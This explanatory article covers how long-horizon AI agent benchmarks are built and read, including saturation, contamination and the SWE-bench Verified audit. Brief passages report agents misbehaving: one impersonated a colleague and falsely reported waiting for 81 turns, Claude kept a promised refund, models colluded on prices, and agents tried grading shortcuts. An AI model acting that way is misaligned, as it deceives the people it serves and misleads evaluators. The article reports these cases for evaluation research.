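# Long-horizon task benchmarks for AI agents: how they are built and how to read their results

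## What counts as a long task, and why benchmarks stop being informative

A long-horizon benchmark is a set of tasks that would each take a skilled person hours, days or weeks, and a method for deciding whether an AI system has completed them. The best-known ones draw on software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, where a computer can check much of the work. Researchers use the results to compare AI systems, track progress over years and forecast when they will be able to do longer tasks. Many AI developers have also committed to choosing safety precautions based on measured capabilities, so a badly built benchmark can do harm outside research.

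### One eight-hour task

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes a task that takes a person about eight hours. The goal is to make a Python program for backtesting (replaying trades against past market data) about 30 times faster by writing custom CUDA kernels, which are small programs that run on a graphics processor, without changing what the program does.

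An *agent* here is a language model that acts in steps, using tools such as a command line, with no human help during the task. An agent working on the backtesting program might profile the code, write a kernel, find that the results no longer match, and go back to an earlier step. The model itself only produces text, and the software around it, called the *harness* or scaffold, runs the commands it writes and returns the output. The harness also controls how much of the history the model receives at each step, and ends the run at a set limit of time or tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). A score therefore measures the model and the harness together.

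A *grader* then determines whether the work counts. It may be a test program, a written rubric or a person. For the backtesting task, the grader must check that the program still behaves correctly and that it runs fast enough. Kwa and colleagues used only automatic graders, and where a grader produced a continuous score, they converted it to a pass or fail at a threshold meant to represent human performance. They computed their scores on a *task suite*, a fixed set of 170 tasks that includes the backtesting task and ranges from one-second choices between file names to a 30-hour software project.

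Most of the team worked at METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems. Its measurements dominate this subject. METR is not a regulator. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that AI companies decide what access to give METR, and that critics therefore doubt how well it can serve as a check on them.

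### Three meanings of "long"

The eight hours above are the time a person would take. *Task length* in this sense measures difficulty, but people regularly mistake it for how long an agent can keep working. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against this reading and notes that agents that succeed are typically several times faster than people, partly because they take fewer actions. They can often write in one go what a programmer would build up by trial and error, and they need to look up less.

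The amount of work an agent does on a task is a different quantity from the task's length. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways to count that work, including tool calls, tokens, clock time and changes made to outside systems. All of these depend on how well the agent does. According to the paper, repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. The paper also retells a run in which an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the next 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The log contains 98 agent actions, only two of which changed anything outside the agent. A count of actions would make this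 a long task, even though asking a colleague a question is a short one.

The remaining meaning of "long" is the number of steps that depend on earlier steps. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) defines a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions or actions needed to complete it. It distinguishes this from long context, which is the number of tokens a model can attend to at once, and from long-term memory, which is whether information survives from one step or session to a later one. METR has a related requirement for its own tasks. It counts solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, since 1,000 people could share the problems. Debugging a complex system is a long task because each repair exposes a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

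*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) is much longer in some of these senses than in others. The agent runs a simulated vending machine. It starts with $500, pays $2 a day, finds suppliers, orders stock by email, sets prices and collects the cash. Each decision is simple, but a run lasts up to 2,000 messages, and most runs used about 25 million tokens over five to ten hours of real time. The work needs no specialist skill, and one person with no preparation played for five hours and finished with $844. By contrast, the eight-hour backtesting task requires expertise that few people have, but an agent that wrote a good kernel early might finish it with a small fraction of those tokens.

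The vending machine was still hard for the models of early 2025 because orders, deliveries and restocking depend on one another across days. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 over five runs, well above the person's result, but its worst run ended at $476, less than it started with. In its shortest run, the model treated orders as delivered before they had arrived, failed to restock, decided to close the business, and tried to contact the FBI when the daily fee kept being charged. Backlund and Petersson found no clear correlation between such breakdowns and when the model's context window filled up. This is evidence against the explanation that the agents failed because they ran out of memory, though it is weak because each model had only five runs.

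A report that an agent "worked for 30 hours" is therefore not enough to judge its ability. In that time, the agent may have done work that would take a human a month or an afternoon, or it may have been waiting for a reply.

### Saturation and contamination

A benchmark is *saturated* when the best agents solve so much of it that it no longer separates them or puts an upper bound on their ability. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures saturation by whether the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest level observed on the benchmark. If the top models bunch together at a low score, the paper calls this stagnation instead, because a new kind of model may spread the scores out again. Reaching human performance is not part of the definition, because models can still differ above that level.

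The saturation index takes the gap between the best and fifth-best scores on a benchmark, divides it by the standard error of that gap to get a ratio R, and computes exp(−R²). Values near 1 mean that noise could explain the whole gap. Of 60 language-model benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or higher, the range labeled high or very high saturation.

The number of benchmarks counted as saturated depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error. To keep huge benchmarks from dominating, they treat a benchmark of n items as if it had only √n. If the best model scores 98% on a benchmark of 100 tasks and the fifth-best scores 94%, their formula gives 0.81, which is high saturation. Counting all 100 tasks gives 0.12, which is low. In their own sensitivity check, only 18% of benchmarks kept the same label when all items were counted, although the ranking of benchmarks hardly changed.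 They also found that larger benchmarks are less saturated, but this is partly because the formula includes n. Older benchmarks were more often saturated (54.5% of those over five years old, against 42.9% of those under two), but that trend on its own was not statistically significant.

*Contamination* is a model's exposure to a benchmark's tasks or answers, during training or the test. It raises scores without raising ability, so a contaminated benchmark can look saturated while agents still cannot do comparable new work. Keeping a benchmark private helps with contamination but doesn't prevent saturation, because agents that improve will saturate a private benchmark too. Akhtar and colleagues found no difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, but only four of their 60 benchmarks were private, so they were unlikely to detect one.

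### Why a test informs only in the middle of its range

Two models can both score 0% on a test, or both score 100%, even if one is much better at the subject than the other. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes the relation between ability and score as an S-curve. The curve is steep where a model's ability roughly matches the difficulty of the test and flat at either end, so a better model gets a visibly better score only on the steep part.

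The loss at the ends can be calculated. Suppose that an agent's chance p of passing a task follows the logistic curve

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d)),

where a is the agent's ability and d the task's difficulty. Kwa and colleagues fit a curve of this family, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. How much does a single attempt reveal about a? That depends on how strongly p responds to a change in a, and on how noisy a pass-or-fail result is. The slope of the logistic curve is p(1 − p). The variance of a pass-or-fail result is also p(1 − p). Fisher information, the standard statistical measure, is the slope squared divided by the variance, which leaves p(1 − p) again.

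The information a task gives, measured as p(1 − p) for a success rate p, is 0.25 at 50%, 0.16 at 80%, just under 0.05 at 95% and about 0.02 at 98%. One task that an agent passes half the time therefore gives as much information as about 13 tasks that it passes 98% of the time. The formula gives the same value at 2% as at 98%, so a benchmark on which every agent scores 2% is equally uninformative.

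Near the ceiling, a leaderboard score looks more precise but is a less precise measure of ability. With 43 tasks of equal difficulty, the standard error of the score falls from about 7.6 percentage points at 50% to 2.1 points at 98%. Over the same range, the standard error of the ability estimate rises from 0.3 to 1.1 units on the scale of *a*, because changes in ability have little effect on the score near the ceiling.

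Faulty tasks make scores near the top even less informative. If 2% of a suite's tasks have wrong answers or broken tests, even a perfect agent scores 98%, and the missing 2% reflects errors in the suite.

Real suites mix easy and hard tasks, and each task adds to the total information the suite provides. To stay useful, a suite needs tasks that current agents complete about half the time. Lee (2026) makes this point about METR in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*: METR needs some tasks that a model can solve and some that it can't to bracket the model's ability.

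### How long hard benchmarks have lasted

Agents have been crossing the informative range quickly. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI maintains. QbitAI (2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, gives the best score at its launch in July 2025 as about 5%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026. The two scores are not strictly comparable because Epoch AI had replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43. GPT-6 Astra failed only one of the 43, and it later solved that problem too.

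OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming issues from open-source projects, after an audit found contamination and faulty tests, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract visual puzzles, remained difficult for much longer. Akhtar and colleagues still named ARC-AGI among the expert-made benchmarks that had resisted saturation, but in July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation verified a score of 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 (*Claude Opus 5*).

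METR's own suites have also approached saturation. In January 2026, one of the 2025 paper's main authors wrote in a note from METR (2026) of "increasing worries as the benchmark nears saturation". METR released an enlarged suite the same month, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described that suite as nearly saturated.

| Benchmark | Introduced | Later state | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
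| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 97.5% by July 2026 | under 7 years |
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | OpenAI abandons it as a measure of coding ability, February 2026 | 18 months |
| METR's first suite (TH1) | March 2025 | Nearing saturation, January 2026 | 10 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025, best score about 5% | 97.6% on the corrected set, September 2026 | 14 months |
| METR's enlarged suite (TH1.1) | January 2026 | Nearly saturated, February 2026 | 1 month |

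The informative period is shorter than the interval in the last column, because a benchmark with an initial score of 5% starts on the flat part of the curve. TH1.1 is a special case because it enlarged an existing suite when the best agents could already do most of that suite's tasks.

### A scale in human time

If each benchmark covers only a year or two of progress, no single benchmark can show a long trend, and 60% on one test has no fixed relation to 60% on its successor. Epoch AI addresses this by estimating one ability score per model from the overlapping results of about 40 benchmarks. This method uses existing data and costs little, but its units have no meaning outside the statistical model. Epoch AI estimated that leading models improved by about 0.6 units a year, which a reader can interpret only by comparing it with other models' scores on the same scale.

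METR instead measures task length by the time a person needs. A *time horizon* is the task length at which an agent is estimated to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. This measure is useful because people who have never seen the tasks can understand hours, and models of very different ability fit on one scale. Kwa and colleagues put GPT-2 (2019) at two seconds and o3 (2025) at 110 minutes. An ordinary percentage score could not have covered both, because any test that GPT-2 can partly pass is trivial for o3. Researchers can also add new tasks later if they find out how long the tasks take a person.

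Task length in human time has no upper limit, but every suite has a longest task, so a suite that uses this scale can still saturate. Once an agent passes nearly all of the longest tasks, the suite can't measure its horizon. METR's next update, published in November 2026 as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), uses a suite known as TH2. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), TH2 adds tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite, and some that are more open-ended.

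## Building tasks that leave room above today's agents

Agents can saturate a benchmark within a year or two, so designers need some tasks that today's agents fail but better agents could pass. Designers have several ways to get such tasks, and each limits what readers can conclude from the scores.

### A wide spread of lengths

METR's suites cover a wide range of task lengths. The first, TH1, combines three collections. Software Atomic Actions (SWAA) contains single decisions that take a person seconds, HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) contains software tasks that take minutes to many hours, and RE-Bench contains machine learning research problems that take eight hours each. The short tasks let Kwa and colleagues measure models as weak as GPT-2, and the long ones left some room to measure later models.

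The drawback is that only a few tasks are informative about any one agent. Just 14 of TH1's 170 tasks would take a person eight hours or more. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated 50% time horizon of just under five hours on this suite, but the confidence interval (the range of values that fit the data) reached 21 hours. In January 2026, METR added 73 HCAST tasks that had since passed its quality checks and removed 15 others, bringing the total to 228. The new suite had 31 tasks that would take eight hours or more, and the upper end of Opus 4.5's interval fell to 12 hours. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 tasks and used estimates for the rest.

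Changing the suite also moved the estimates for models that had not changed. GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. METR switched evaluation software at the same time, but found that this accounted for only a small share of the changes. It thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, because it had no rigid rule for choosing tasks. Anyone who plans to extend a suite should write such a rule before the first release.

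In a suite like this, longer tasks also involve different kinds of work. The shortest tasks are single choices, while the RE-Bench tasks are all machine learning research. An agent that fails the RE-Bench tasks may therefore be bad at research rather than at long work. HCAST reduces this problem because its tasks alone cover much of the range of lengths.

### Projects of 40 to 400 hours

*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has 20 tasks, all of them long. The task writers estimated that an expert would need 40 to 400 hours for each. One task is to rewrite Kubernetes, a system that manages programs across many servers, in another programming language. Others include building a C compiler and building a working copy of the chat service Slack.

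An attempt succeeds only if the finished program passes every required check. The Kubernetes rewrite faces about 3,600 hidden tests. For the Slack copy, a second grader operates the interface as a user would, and the lower of the two grades counts. The advantage of such strict grading is that a pass means something simple: the agent delivered the project. Desai and colleagues ran 13 combinations of model and harness, with five attempts at each task, and none passed 30% of its attempts. (Agents tried some kind of shortcut in 13.8% of runs, but the graders caught every one that the audit identified.)

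Twenty projects are a small sample, however. Each agent's 100 attempts are five tries at each project, but Desai and colleagues calculate error bars as if every attempt were independent. For an agent that passes 30% of its attempts, this gives a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. If the agent always passed or always failed a given project, the repeats would add no information, and the standard error would be √(0.3 × 0.7 / 20), or 10.2 points. The uncertainty about how the agent would do on other projects of this kind lies between those two values.

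The median run used 7.6 million tokens, but the average was 27.2 million because a few runs were enormous, including one of 877 million tokens. Models wrote only about 0.5% of all tokens. Most of the rest was earlier material that the harness sent again at every step. The count also depends heavily on the harness. GPT-5.5 used a median of 0.4 million tokens per run in one harness and 4.8 million in another.

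In August 2026, the data company Mercor (2026) published SWE-Marathon-Ext, a set of twelve tasks that involve copying products such as Google Docs and Figma. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached a mean pass rate of 74% on these tasks, not on the original 20. GPT-5.5 scored 73% on the extension and below 30% on the original, so the gap must come from the tasks, the harness or the scoring.

### Credit for part of the work

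A pass/fail grader gives zero both to an agent that built nearly all of a program and to one that never started. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) divided the 46 command-line tasks in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* into subtasks to tell such agents apart. For many of the tasks, they built a complete program for a professional problem, such as finding heatwaves and droughts in climate data, and then broke it for the agent to repair.

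The grader gives each subtask k a score r_k between 0 and 1. The reward R for the whole task is the weighted average

R = Σ w_k r_k / Σ w_k,

where the weights w_k are equal by default. The paper counts a task as solved at R ≥ 0.95 and also reports a stricter count at R = 1. How much the lower threshold forgives depends on how finely the designers divided the task. With 20 equal pass-or-fail subtasks, an agent can miss one and still reach 0.95. With ten, a single miss gives 0.9, and the two thresholds amount to the same thing.

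xAI's Grok 4.5 did best, with 28.3% of tasks at the 0.95 threshold and 19.6% at the perfect one. Averaged over all 17 models, the rates were 6.4% and 3.2%. Ten models solved nothing perfectly, so a strict leaderboard would have put them all in last place together. The average reward separates them. Kimi K2.6, for example, solved no task even at 0.95, but it got as far as 0.94 on one and averaged 0.25.

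Partial credit therefore adds room at the bottom of the scale but leaves the maximum at 1. It helps with saturation indirectly, because designers can include tasks that no agent finishes and still rank the agents. However, an average reward is hard to interpret. With equal weights, a ten-minute subtask counts as much as a ten-hour one, so R = 0.5 doesn't mean the agent did half the work. A half-repaired climate program may also be useless to the person who needs it.

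Some benchmarks combine very long projects with graded scores. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* (2026) describes a benchmark that gives agents up to 20 hours for each of 34 tasks, such as rewriting the version-control program git in another language, and scores each result from 0 to 100%.

### Scores without a maximum

A simulation can avoid the 100% limit. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a simulated company to run for a year, starting with $200,000. The agent accepts contracts, assigns employees to them and pays monthly salaries, which rise with every completed contract. Clients who trust the company give it easier work, so good early choices help for months. About a third of the clients secretly increase the work after the agent accepts, which makes the deadline almost impossible to meet. The agent sees only the last 20 turns and has to write down anything else it needs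 to remember, including which clients to avoid.

The score is the money left at the end of the year. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged $1.27 million over three runs, and Zhipu AI's GLM-5 averaged $1.21 million at about one eleventh of the computing cost. Seven of the 12 models ended with less than they started with. If the test had measured only whether the company made a profit, the five models that made one would have tied. There must be a maximum score, since the staff is fixed and the year ends, but the designers don't need to know it, and better agents can keep scoring higher until they get close to it.

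A score on this scale, such as $1.27 million, doesn't correspond to any number of hours of human work. Measuring task length requires timing people until they reach a definite result, such as a working program. A person running the simulated company is finished only when the year ends, and working more slowly wouldn't necessarily earn more. A designer could set a target, such as the median score of skilled people, and time how long people take to reach it, but that would turn the simulation back into a pass/fail task that all agents would eventually pass.

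Differences in dollars don't measure differences in skill either. Turning $200,000 into $1.27 million takes steady growth of about 17% a month. Doubling the final amount would take about 24% a month, a growth rate less than 50% higher.

Vending-Bench has the same kind of score. The second version lasts a simulated year, adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and refund demands, and averages the final balance over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports scores of $8,017 for Claude Opus 4.6, $5,478 for Gemini 3 and $3,591 for GPT-5.2. It also says that Claude promised a customer a refund for an expired chocolate bar and then kept the money. The score counts money saved this way the same as money earned through better planning.

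The latest reported figure comes from a version in which several models compete. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182 against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. The increase from $8,017 doesn't measure progress, because the new amount depends on what the rivals did. For instance, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it.

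### Problems that nobody has solved

Problems that no human has solved leave room above the best people as well as the best agents. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) collects 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website of Erdős's problems, picked conjectures he considered interesting and difficult from the 652 that were still open. An agent has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, so grading requires neither an answer key nor a mathematician. Each model gets one attempt per problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours.

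The immediate difficulty with such problems is that when several models score zero, the benchmark cannot rank them. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that, as of September 1, GPT-6 Astra had solved two of the 68 problems and the four other models had solved none. Some failures may also have little to do with finding a proof, because writing one in Lean can be a huge project in itself. An OpenAI model's solution to a different Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing and 1.2 million lines of code in Lean.

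The benchmark's headroom then shrank quickly. By October 29, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, with or without AI. Many of those solutions came from a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. This total differs from a model's score, which excludes outside solutions and attempts with larger budgets.

Once a solution is public, later models may learn it in training. Epoch AI's remedy is to leave out such problems and compare all models on the remaining ones. This makes later scores more trustworthy but is unfair to earlier models. If the two problems GPT-6 Astra solved are removed, its September score falls from two out of 68 to zero out of 66, although its ability hasn't changed. Unsolved problems also can't be placed on a scale of human time, because nobody knows how long a person would need to solve them.

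### Building tasks automatically

All of these designs need people to find or write each task. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to automate much of that work in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*. They kept the 46 original tasks, repaired defects, and added one optimization task and 30 reconstruction tasks, for a total of 77.

A reconstruction task starts from a program that already works, such as one that simulates how sound travels through a room. The builders run it on a range of cases with different settings. They show the agent the inputs and outputs of six cases, keep three hidden, and withhold the program. The agent must write a program that gives the right outputs for the hidden cases too. The original program supplies the correct answers, so nobody has to write them by hand, and the same procedure works for chemistry, maps or scanned documents.

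GPT-6 Astra leads this version with 48.1% of tasks at the 0.95 threshold and 42.9% at the perfect one. Compared with Grok 4.5's 28.3% in the first version, that looks like rapid progress, but the number of tasks solved at 0.95 in each part gives a different picture:

| Model | First version: 46 tasks, 90 minutes each | Version 2.0: 47 non-reconstruction tasks, three hours each | Version 2.0: 30 reconstruction tasks, three hours each |
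|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 13 | not run | not run |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 14 | 18 |
| GPT-6 Astra | not run | 13 | 24 |

GPT-6 Astra solves as many of the non-reconstruction tasks as Grok 4.5 did in half the time, so its higher total comes from the new tasks. The same GPT-5.6 Sol model went from 7 to 14 after the builders doubled the time limit and repaired tasks, so a low score in the first version was partly due to the shorter time limit and the defects.

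The 30 reconstruction tasks also share a template. An agent that is good at inferring a program from examples will do well on most of them, so they provide less independent evidence than 30 unrelated tasks would. Six examples may not determine what the program should do. Two sensible programs could agree on all six and differ on the hidden three, and only the one that matches the original, including any bugs, would pass.

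Models can introduce further errors when they help to write or check the test. Li and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to review whether each task's instructions matched its grader, and later scored the same model on the benchmark. A model may approve an ambiguous instruction because it interprets it as the task's author intended. Other models that interpret the instruction differently then lose points, which gives the reviewing model an advantage unrelated to ability. DeepSeek-V4-Pro placed eighth among the 15 models, which neither confirms nor rules out such an advantage.

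In FrontierMath Erdős, AI wrote the Lean versions of 18 conjectures. If a Lean version left out a condition, it might be easy to disprove, and Lean would correctly accept a proof about the wrong problem. Bloom reviewed each of these versions against the original, and a second model can't fully replace that kind of check.

### Low scores with different causes

A task is hard because of its length when a skilled person could do each part, but the parts depend on one another, so an early mistake spoils later work. Agents can also score low because the task leaves out information they need or because its test is faulty, and the leaderboard looks the same in all three cases.

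Luo, Zhang and colleagues designed *UltraHorizon* to make information scarce. Agents explore simulated environments to discover hidden rules, making more than 400 tool calls per run in the heaviest setting. People scored much higher than agents, which shows that the tasks are solvable and that the agents have a real weakness. But that weakness may be in exploration, so an agent that fails here might still complete a 400-step project if it were given the rules.

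Bad specification is worse, because the grader then tests for something the agent had no way to know. In the first Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, hidden tests rename data fields, remove values and wrap files in extra layers of encoding. A careful engineer would expect some of these changes in real data. But if nothing in the instructions or files hints at a particular change, the agent fails for not guessing it, and a more capable agent will fail too, so the task only seems to leave room for progress.

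These faults are common even in careful work. When METR revised TH1, it removed 15 tasks and changed the definitions of 40 more, about a third of the suite. The usual reasons were confusing descriptions, scoring errors, and tasks that were easy to pass without doing the work.

Choosing tasks because agents fail them raises the share of broken tasks. Suppose 10 of 100 candidate tasks are impossible to pass because they are broken, and an agent passes 80% of the other 90. Keeping only the tasks the agent failed leaves 18 sound tasks and 10 broken ones, so the broken tasks' share rises from 10% to 36%. Li and colleagues tuned the difficulty of their first version by running DeepSeek-V4-Pro repeatedly, although they also required that a reference solution earn full marks. In version 2.0, no model scored above 0.2 on nine tasks, eight of which involve auditing and repairing a program. Li and colleagues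 attribute the low scores to the difficulty of sustained debugging. That may be right, but a flaw shared by the instructions or graders of those eight tasks would produce the same pattern.

A reference solution doesn't show that a task can be solved from its instructions, because the solution's author knows what the grader checks. A better test is to give the task to a skilled person who has seen only the instructions. As a cheaper check, Desai and colleagues typically run three attempts with leading agents and read the logs to see whether the agent or the task was at fault. To test whether length makes a task hard, a designer can start the agent from correct, partly finished work. If the agent can complete every part this way but not the whole task, the individual parts aren't what makes it hard.

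### What building costs

Most of the expense is skilled people's time. Epoch AI's *Open Problems*, which covers another set of unsolved mathematics problems, lists payments to mathematicians as the main cost, because both the problems and the programs that check solutions take a lot of work. Each SWE-Marathon task needed a working environment, a hidden grader and a complete reference solution, and eleven people wrote the 20 tasks in the benchmark. Many drafts are discarded. Li and colleagues started with 120 candidates for their first version and kept 46.

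Timing people adds a cost proportional to task length. To time two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours, a designer has to pay for 3,200 hours of specialist work, which is more than a year and a half of full-time employment, plus the time spent on failed attempts.

Trial runs are also expensive now. At list prices, one run of GPT-6 Astra on all 77 tasks of Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0 costs about $30,600, so three trial runs per task would cost about $92,000. The actual cost is probably lower, because this estimate leaves out discounts for text that the harness sends repeatedly. Desai and colleagues put a full evaluation on SWE-Marathon at tens of thousands of dollars and recommend it for occasional use only.

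Reusing existing material can cut these costs. Epoch AI took Lean statements for 50 of the 68 Erdős conjectures from a public collection that Google DeepMind maintains. METR drew the new tasks in TH1.1 from HCAST, which it had already written. Such material is limited, however, and if it is public, an agent may have seen the task or its solution before the test.

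## Keeping answers away from the agent

A task's solution can reach an agent during training or during the test, and a benchmark's designers control only part of either.

### How answers leak

Public tasks enter training data because AI developers collect text and code from the open web. SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its problems from bug reports that programmers had already resolved in 12 open-source Python projects. The repairs and the tests were on the code-sharing site GitHub before the benchmark existed.

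Agents can also find answers while they work. A repository copied with its full history may contain the change that fixed the bug, and an agent with internet access can search for the original discussion of it. Sometimes the answer is in the task itself. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a manual check by Aleithan and colleagues, who found that the issue text or comments contained the solution for 32.67% of successful patches (code changes).

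A developer can also train a model on close imitations of a benchmark. METR's HCAST paper describes each task, and *How to game the METR plot* argues that a developer could use these descriptions to choose what to train on. By the post's count, METR had only six tasks between two and four hours long, most of them from cybersecurity contests. Training on other contests could raise a model's time horizon even if the model never saw a METR task. The model would be better at such contests, but readers would take the higher time horizon as evidence about software work in general.

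Finally, people with access to tasks can share them. One HCAST contributor wrote a task that METR classed as fully private. In *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, they point out that METR could hardly have discovered or prevented it if the contributor had reused the idea elsewhere or shared a solution.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 because many problems in the original SWE-bench had vague instructions or unfair tests. Three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. The agent receives the bug report and the code from before the repair. Its patch must pass hidden tests. Some of these check the repair, and others check that the rest of the program still works.

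By February 2026, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers investigated whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark. They audited the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138:

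| Fault | Problems (calculated from the percentages) | Share of the 138 audited | Share of all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests demand one particular implementation | 49 | 35.5% | 9.8% |
| Tests check features the instructions don't mention | 26 | 18.8% | 5.2% |
| Other faults | 7 | 5.1% | 1.4% |
| Total | 82 | 59.4% | 16.4% |

In one problem, the agent has to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the instructions never mention that name, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. Another problem comes from a code change that fixed three bugs in a mathematics library. The instructions describe only one of the bugs, but the tests cover all three.

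OpenAI found faults in 59.4% of the 138 SWE-bench Verified problems it audited, but it picked those problems because o3 often failed them, which raises the share of faulty ones. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the full 500. This is a minimum, because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362, and o3 may have passed some faulty ones by remembering what the tests required. If no agent could legitimately pass the 82 faulty problems, the highest legitimate score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time.

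OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of them, which involves the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the instructions don't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. Unfair tests like this therefore favor contaminated models, which can remember requirements that the instructions omit.

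To look for more cases, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For every problem, GPT-5 received the description, the tests and the *gold patch*, which is the original human-written fix. It had 15 turns to draw out details and could change its approach between turns. A judge model rated how much new, task-specific information each answer contained. When the rating was "strong", another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much.

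All three models reproduced a gold patch or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash returned the corrected pattern for checking usernames when given only the problem's ID, which is hard to explain without exposure in training. But OpenAI published only examples, not a count of contaminated problems, so the audit doesn't show how much of any model's score comes from memorization.

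OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The same procedure found fewer and milder cases there, and no model produced a complete gold patch word for word.

### Testing for contamination

A recall test like OpenAI's needs a comparison group, because a model that knows a project well can guess a lot about it. *Cross-Context Verification* reports that Liang and colleagues asked models which files a repair would involve. Models were right up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified and up to 53% of the time on projects outside the benchmark, so only the difference is evidence of contamination.

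In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) revealed each SWE-bench Verified problem piece by piece to models that could not see the code. Human experts checked whether the answers contained details the models had not yet been given. Every model showed signs of exposure on more than 65% of the problems and recalled parts of the patch or tests on more than 18%. The lower figure is better evidence of memorized solutions, because a model can count toward the higher one just by naming the right file.

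A developer can exclude the problems that its model seems to remember. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that Anthropic did this for the headline scores of Claude Opus 4.7 on three versions of SWE-bench. But if each developer applies its own filter, their scores no longer cover the same problems.

Other tests examine the solutions an agent writes. *SWE Atlas* compares successful patches with the gold patches and finds too little similarity for word-for-word copying. It acknowledges that this doesn't rule out contamination, since a model may remember how a repair works and write it in different code. *Cross-Context Verification* proposes running the same task in separate sessions, on the theory that a memorized answer will stay the same while real reasoning will vary. This should work better for long programs than for one-line repairs, which all competent programmers might write the same way.

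Another test for contamination is to compare a model's results on equally hard problems from before and after its training cut-off (the date of its latest training data). If the model does much better on the earlier problems, contamination is a likely cause. *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025) cites the original SWE-bench paper's claim that an issue's difficulty doesn't correlate with its date. But recent models' training data can include every SWE-bench problem, so the test now requires newer problems, which may differ in difficulty.

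The comparison of public and private tasks has the same weakness. Suppose a model trained before a benchmark's publication scores 40% on the public tasks and 35% on the private ones, and a later model scores 75% and 55%. The earlier model's five-point gap must come from difficulty or chance. The later model's 20-point gap suggests contamination, but only if there are enough tasks. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) describes a benchmark with 24 public and 76 private tasks. If such tasks were pass-or-fail and agents passed about half, the standard error of the gap would be about 12 points, so chance alone could explain a 20-point gap.

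METR's HCAST labels record whether a task is fully private or has a public problem, a public solution, or a public solution that is easy to memorize. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that about 34% of HCAST's tasks have public solutions, though it is unclear how many of these are in TH1. An HCAST contributor recalculated METR's trend using only fully private HCAST tasks, which moved the projected date for month-long tasks to mid-2039. METR researchers replied that this had removed all the short tasks, so early models passed nothing and dropped out of the trend. After the contributor restored the short SWAA tasks, which METR has also kept private, the date was mid-2030, only about half a year later than with the full suite.

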